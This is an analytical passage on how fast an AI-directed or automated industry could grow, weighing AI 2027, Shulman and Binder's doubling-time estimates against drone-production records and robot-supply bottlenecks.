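*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turns a similar model into a story. In 2028 the United States and China each set up special economic zones, where the government waives most rules and an AI plans the whole economy. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs move there for high pay. Some of the new factories make consumer goods and some make weapons, but most capacity is used to build more capacity. By the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month.

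The zones' economy would double in about a year if it had to supply itself. It doubles faster in the story because it can trade with the human economy. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that trade matters most at the start, when the zones are small and can buy or dismantle a lot of existing equipment, and that the zones later need more than the human economy can supply.

An appendix explains where the doubling time comes from. The world economy now doubles about every 20 years, and China's has at times doubled in under ten. The scenario speeds up growth roughly 30-fold (about 1.5 orders of magnitude), which shortens the 20-year doubling time to seven or eight months.

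The main physical evidence is the weight of Tesla's car factory in Shanghai. The plant makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tonnes each, or 1.5 million tonnes. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate the factory's own weight from the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tonnes and has about 60 per cent of the factory's floor area. On that basis the factory would weigh about 600,000 tonnes, so it would produce its own weight in cars in about five months.

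But most of a car's weight is steel, aluminium and battery materials that other companies mined and refined. A plant that bought finished parts and only bolted them together would do even better on this test. Vyriy's line, at its claimed speed, finishes 160 FPV drones in eight hours. If each drone weighed a kilogram and the benches and tools weighed a tonne, the line would produce its own weight in about a week, but it could not make its own benches or soldering irons. The weight comparison shows how fast materials can move through a factory, but gives little indication of how fast an economy could build another factory along with the mines, steelworks and power stations behind it.

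Whether a million robots a month is plausible depends on the kind of robot. The world made about 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, most of them vacuum cleaners, so it already makes more than a million simple robots a month. A million humanoids a month would be 750 times the 2025 rate and would require 72 million planetary gearboxes a year, 24 times present output. Denain and Rivière think a 10- to 30-fold rise in gearbox output is possible by 2030 after a demand shock, but they estimate it would take about three years, much longer than the scenario allows.

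Kokotajlo and colleagues get around this by assuming that a million superintelligent AIs could convert existing factories about five times as fast as the United States did in the Second World War. They call the estimate a reasonable guess and say they are very uncertain about it.

### Shulman's argument

AI 2027 refers readers to a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast with Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on advanced AI. Shulman compares the car industry, which makes over 60 million cars a year, with robot makers, which produce hundreds of thousands of industrial robots. If car plants were converted to make the same weight of robots, they could produce a billion human-sized robots a year. Until there were enough robots, billions of people with smartphones could do the manual work under AI instruction. Shulman thinks this could make workers in many countries five or ten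 times as productive, though he adds that his estimate ignores the time needed to build tools for them.

He then calculates that a $50,000 robot that matched a top factory worker around the clock would do a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of work a year and pay for itself within months. Like Forethought, he points out that this financial return overstates physical growth, because a factory that owners now pay off over ten years would have to earn back its cost in one, which could raise capital costs tenfold. He expects larger production runs, better designs and the end of wages for skilled staff to cut costs by a similar factor, and concludes that the number of robots could double in less than a year at first, and later in months.

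The two tenfold figures are rough estimates from a conversation, but the conclusion that doubling takes between a few months and a little over a year holds even if the estimated savings are far off. If a robot's work is worth $300,000 a year and its whole $50,000 cost is factory cost spread over ten years, the doubling time would be about 15 months without any savings, nine months with threefold savings and five months with tenfold savings.

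A shortage of parts would make it hard to build a billion humanoid robots a year. With six planetary gearboxes each, they would need 2,000 times as many of these gearboxes as the world now makes. Car plants could supply the metal and much of the assembly, but manufacturers would first have to build nearly all of the gearbox industry.

### Counting the whole supply chain

Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has tried to include the suppliers. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Together with data on buildings and machines, they show how much steel, machinery and electricity the economy needs to make more steel, machinery and electricity. For a simplified economy with a single product, the calculation is:

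growth rate = (yearly output − materials used up − replacement of worn-out equipment) / value of equipment

For example, suppose an economy made $100 of goods a year, using $70 of equipment. If it used up $40 of the goods as materials and $10 as replacements, it would have $50 left to expand with, so it could grow at 50/70, or about 0.7 a year. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate, so it would double in about a year. The full calculation does the same for about 400 industries at once and finds the mix that grows fastest.

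The technical series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) sets out the calculation in detail. It assumes today's production methods, with robots at $30,000 each and computers replacing every worker. Each row of the table adds an assumption to those in the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Doubling time, wartime shifts | Doubling time, every machine running all week |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 10 months | 6 months |
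| Robots and computers cost money | 11 months | 7 months |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 12 months | 7 months |
| Factories and equipment take time to arrive | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

This is a stronger basis for a doubling time of about a year than the weight of a car factory, since it includes mines, power stations and steelworks. But the calculation is for a hypothetical economy. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery makes up 17.1 per cent of output, compared with 1.1 per cent of American output now, and primary metals make up 6.7 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent. The economy would first have to build up these industries.

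Binder estimates that this change would take several years. Electricity generation is already large and expensive to expand, and he finds that it would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot output would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, and an economy that switched to solar, batteries and nuclear power would double in closer to two years than one.

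His estimates could also be too slow, because they assume the production methods of 2017, which engineers designed around human workers. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* lets the planner choose cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and the best methods from any period since 1947, and calculates doubling times of four to eight months.

### Assembly is not self-reproduction

The doubling time of Ukraine's drone output was about eight months in 2024 and 14 months in 2025, close to the doubling times in these models. The similarity is a coincidence and doesn't test the models. Ukrainian workshops assembled drones from parts, whereas Forethought, Shulman and Binder try to estimate how fast an industry could produce everything it needs, including its own machines.

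Drone makers could grow quickly because they used only a tiny share of the output of very large industries. Ten million FPV drones a year would use about 0.2 per cent of the world's output of neodymium magnets. From that level, drone production could double almost nine times before it needed every magnet in the world, so at one doubling a year it could grow for nearly nine years without any new magnet factories. Competition from other buyers would limit growth long before then. Humanoid robot makers have much less room to grow. Present gearbox output would allow them to grow about 30-fold, or five doublings, which would take two and a half years at their recent pace.

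An industry that supplies itself cannot draw on a larger one, so to double, it has to double its drone lines, motor plants, magnet factories, rare-earth refineries and mines, as well as the power stations that run them and the chip plants that make their controllers. Spare capacity can make up for a slow supplier for a while, but after that the industry can grow only as fast as its slowest-growing essential part, unless it started with much more of that part than it needed.

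Chip plants may be the slowest to expand. In the discussion below *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader suggested that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year would be harder than doubling anything else, because the industry is extremely complex and its equipment takes a long time to arrive. The series' author replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that planners could make up for slow deliveries by building more chip capacity early on, but accepted that the tables might hide such a bottleneck inside a larger industry. Chips could still be a bottleneck despite their small share of costs, because spending more doesn't always speed up deliveries.

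The drone record is still useful for the early stage that AI 2027 describes, when the new economy is small and depends on the old one. Alabuga started with Iranian kits, and Russia's jet-powered drones use Chinese engines. Both cases suggest that an AI-run industry with willing suppliers could grow very fast for a few years without being able to reproduce itself. They also suggest that the suppliers' governments would have some control over the industry until it could.

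### Three cases over three years

Directing, expanding and automating an industry are easiest to tell apart over a fixed period. The cases below start from Denain and Rivière's estimate that the world made 16 million drones in 2025, and apply published figures to that total.

| Case | Output after three years | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| AI directs existing plants | 20–35 million drones a year if machines set the pace; up to 96 million if workers do | Machines in the parts factories |
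| AI adds plants, and people build and staff them | 90–170 million drones a year | Time to open and start up new plants, above all motor plants |
| AI runs a fully automated supply chain | Electricity supply not yet doubled, starting from today's economy | Machinery first, then power |

**AI directs existing plants.** Forethought's factors for better workers and better-run firms multiply to six, which would raise drone output to 96 million a year. Its third factor, more manual workers, belongs in the next case because they would need new workplaces. A sixfold increase from the same buildings is plausible only where manual work limits output, and most drone parts are made by machines that wind, mould, etch and solder. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, moving every American plant to wartime shifts raises the free-labour growth rate from 0.61 to 0.85 a year, which implies about a third more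 output from the same machines. Running every machine around the clock would roughly double output. These figures suggest the world could make 20 to 35 million drones a year.

In Ukraine, where makers already have more capacity than orders, money could stop growth even sooner.

**AI adds plants.** Given a demand shock like those of past mobilisations, the corrected range of 1.4 to 1.7 implies that world drone output would grow 1.8- to 2.2-fold a year. After three years, output would reach 90 to 170 million drones.

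Making 170 million drones a year would take about half a million workers, based on Tsybulko's estimate that 20 million a year takes 50,000 to 60,000 people, parts makers included. The American aircraft industry employed four times that number in 1943, so labor would not limit production. Motors are a harder problem, because the drones would need 680 million of them, at least ten times as many as the world's drones used in 2025.

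Most of the motors would have to come from new plants, and the result depends mainly on how long those plants take to open. If the first ones opened after nine months, about as fast as Chinese builders can manage, output would have to grow 2.2- to 2.8-fold a year for the remaining 27 months. If they took two years, output would have to rise six- to tenfold in the final year, which no large industry in the wartime record managed. AI could help by getting production lines to work sooner, as the failure of the Mesquite shell plant suggests, but most of the gain would go to whoever could build in China.

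**AI runs a fully automated chain.** An automated economy that already had the right mix of industries would grow about sixfold in three years on wartime shifts, or 17-fold if its machines never stopped. If people consumed part of the output, it would grow only about 2.6-fold on wartime shifts. When Binder's model starts from today's economy, the electricity supply has not doubled after three years, because so much early output goes into machinery.

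The automated economy could still make many drones by supplying drone plants first, since small drones use so little of an industrial economy's output. At $350 each, 100 million FPV drones would cost $35 billion, or 1.3 per cent of what American manufacturers add in value each year, and a billion would cost about 13 per cent. A government that wanted 100 million drones could therefore get them from existing suppliers and a few hundred new motor plants, and robots that build robots would make little difference within three years. Such robots would matter much more for billions of drones, or for large numbers of ships, missiles and heavy robots, which use far more steel and energy.

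Robots might gradually join the workforce in the human-staffed case. Denain and Rivière expect them to help build factories and parts only after the first few waves of production, once many capable robots are at work. If so, adding plants with human labour would become harder to distinguish from a self-expanding industry towards the end of the three years, and the estimate of 170 million drones could be too low.

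### Slow robots, missing people and the replies

The timetable in all these models starts when robots can do whatever manual workers do. Sceptics doubt that such robots will come soon, or spread quickly once they do. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the research organisation METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, debate when AI systems could keep themselves running and expanding if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at under 10 per cent within 20 years, and his median guess is 50 years.

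Lee's evidence comes from robots that already work. Six years before the conversation, he reported on Starship's pavement delivery robots and expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still uncommon. Waymo's driverless taxis also work, but Lee expects them to take years more to replace most ordinary taxis. He thinks that even after someone builds a humanoid robot with human abilities, it would take 10 to 20 years to make 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable ones.

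Repairs are a large part of his case. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week costs more than its purchase price. Forethought calculates the payback time for a robot that works day and night at twice a normal worker's pace, so long repairs would lengthen the doubling time. A robot that spent half its time in the workshop would take ten months to pay for itself instead of five, before counting spare parts.

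Cotra replies that the robots' main weakness is probably their control software, not their bodies, and that AI progress could quickly fix the software in existing machines. She also asks whether a clear trend, such as output doubling every year, would be worth extrapolating. Lee agrees that costs become predictable once production is rising, but says reliability does not. Neither can point to much evidence, because humanoids do so little useful work today. Starship is also an imperfect comparison, because it delivers cheap lunches to students and a government that feared losing a war would pay far more for a working robot.

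The last few jobs done by people may also be hard to automate. Someone has to clear a jammed machine, climb a telephone pole or be at a particular mine in Chile when it needs attention. Lee doubts that thousands of people could do all of this for an AI-run civilisation and suggests it would take tens of millions. Cotra thinks thousands might be enough, working alongside millions of robots. Lee also points to unwritten knowledge, such as the settings that keep one chip-making machine in Taiwan working. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this kind of knowledge because it would be profitable, and expects capable systems to work out the rest by trial and error.

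Economists make a more general version of this objection. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, describes a paper by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which the tasks that are hardest to automate hold back the rest. Jones and Tonetti find that output would be only about 4 per cent higher by 2040, and that explosive growth might become detectable some time after 2100. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers.

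Binder's calculation holds if most people can learn the remaining task and do it anywhere. It holds less well for Lee's mine in Chile or a chip plant's night shift, where the available workers may lack the skills or live too far away. Ukraine's drone firms, for example, can train assemblers quickly but struggle to find engineers.

The other obstacle is getting people to take orders from an AI. Lee accepts that an AI could run a society by directing people through cameras and earpieces, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he doesn't think people would put up with it. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that high pay would persuade enough of them. Many people already work long shifts at Alabuga, including some who were recruited from abroad and reportedly cannot leave, so an AI backed by a state might not need to do much persuading.

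Governments could also refuse to allow robot industry, but Shulman argues in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* that some country would allow it. He cites the United Arab Emirates, which built up Dubai by welcoming construction, and says a state that allowed robot industry could become many times richer and perhaps militarily dominant. Binder argues the same, adding that even if the United States and China both stopped, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the machines.

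That would be hard, but governments would have more leverage in the early stages than these arguments suggest. A small state that welcomed robot factories would still have to import gearboxes, chips and machine tools from a few countries, just as Ukraine's drone makers import magnets. Export controls worked poorly against Russia because Chinese firms kept selling to it. Such a state would therefore be easiest to slow down before it could make its own machines, but the main suppliers would have to act together.
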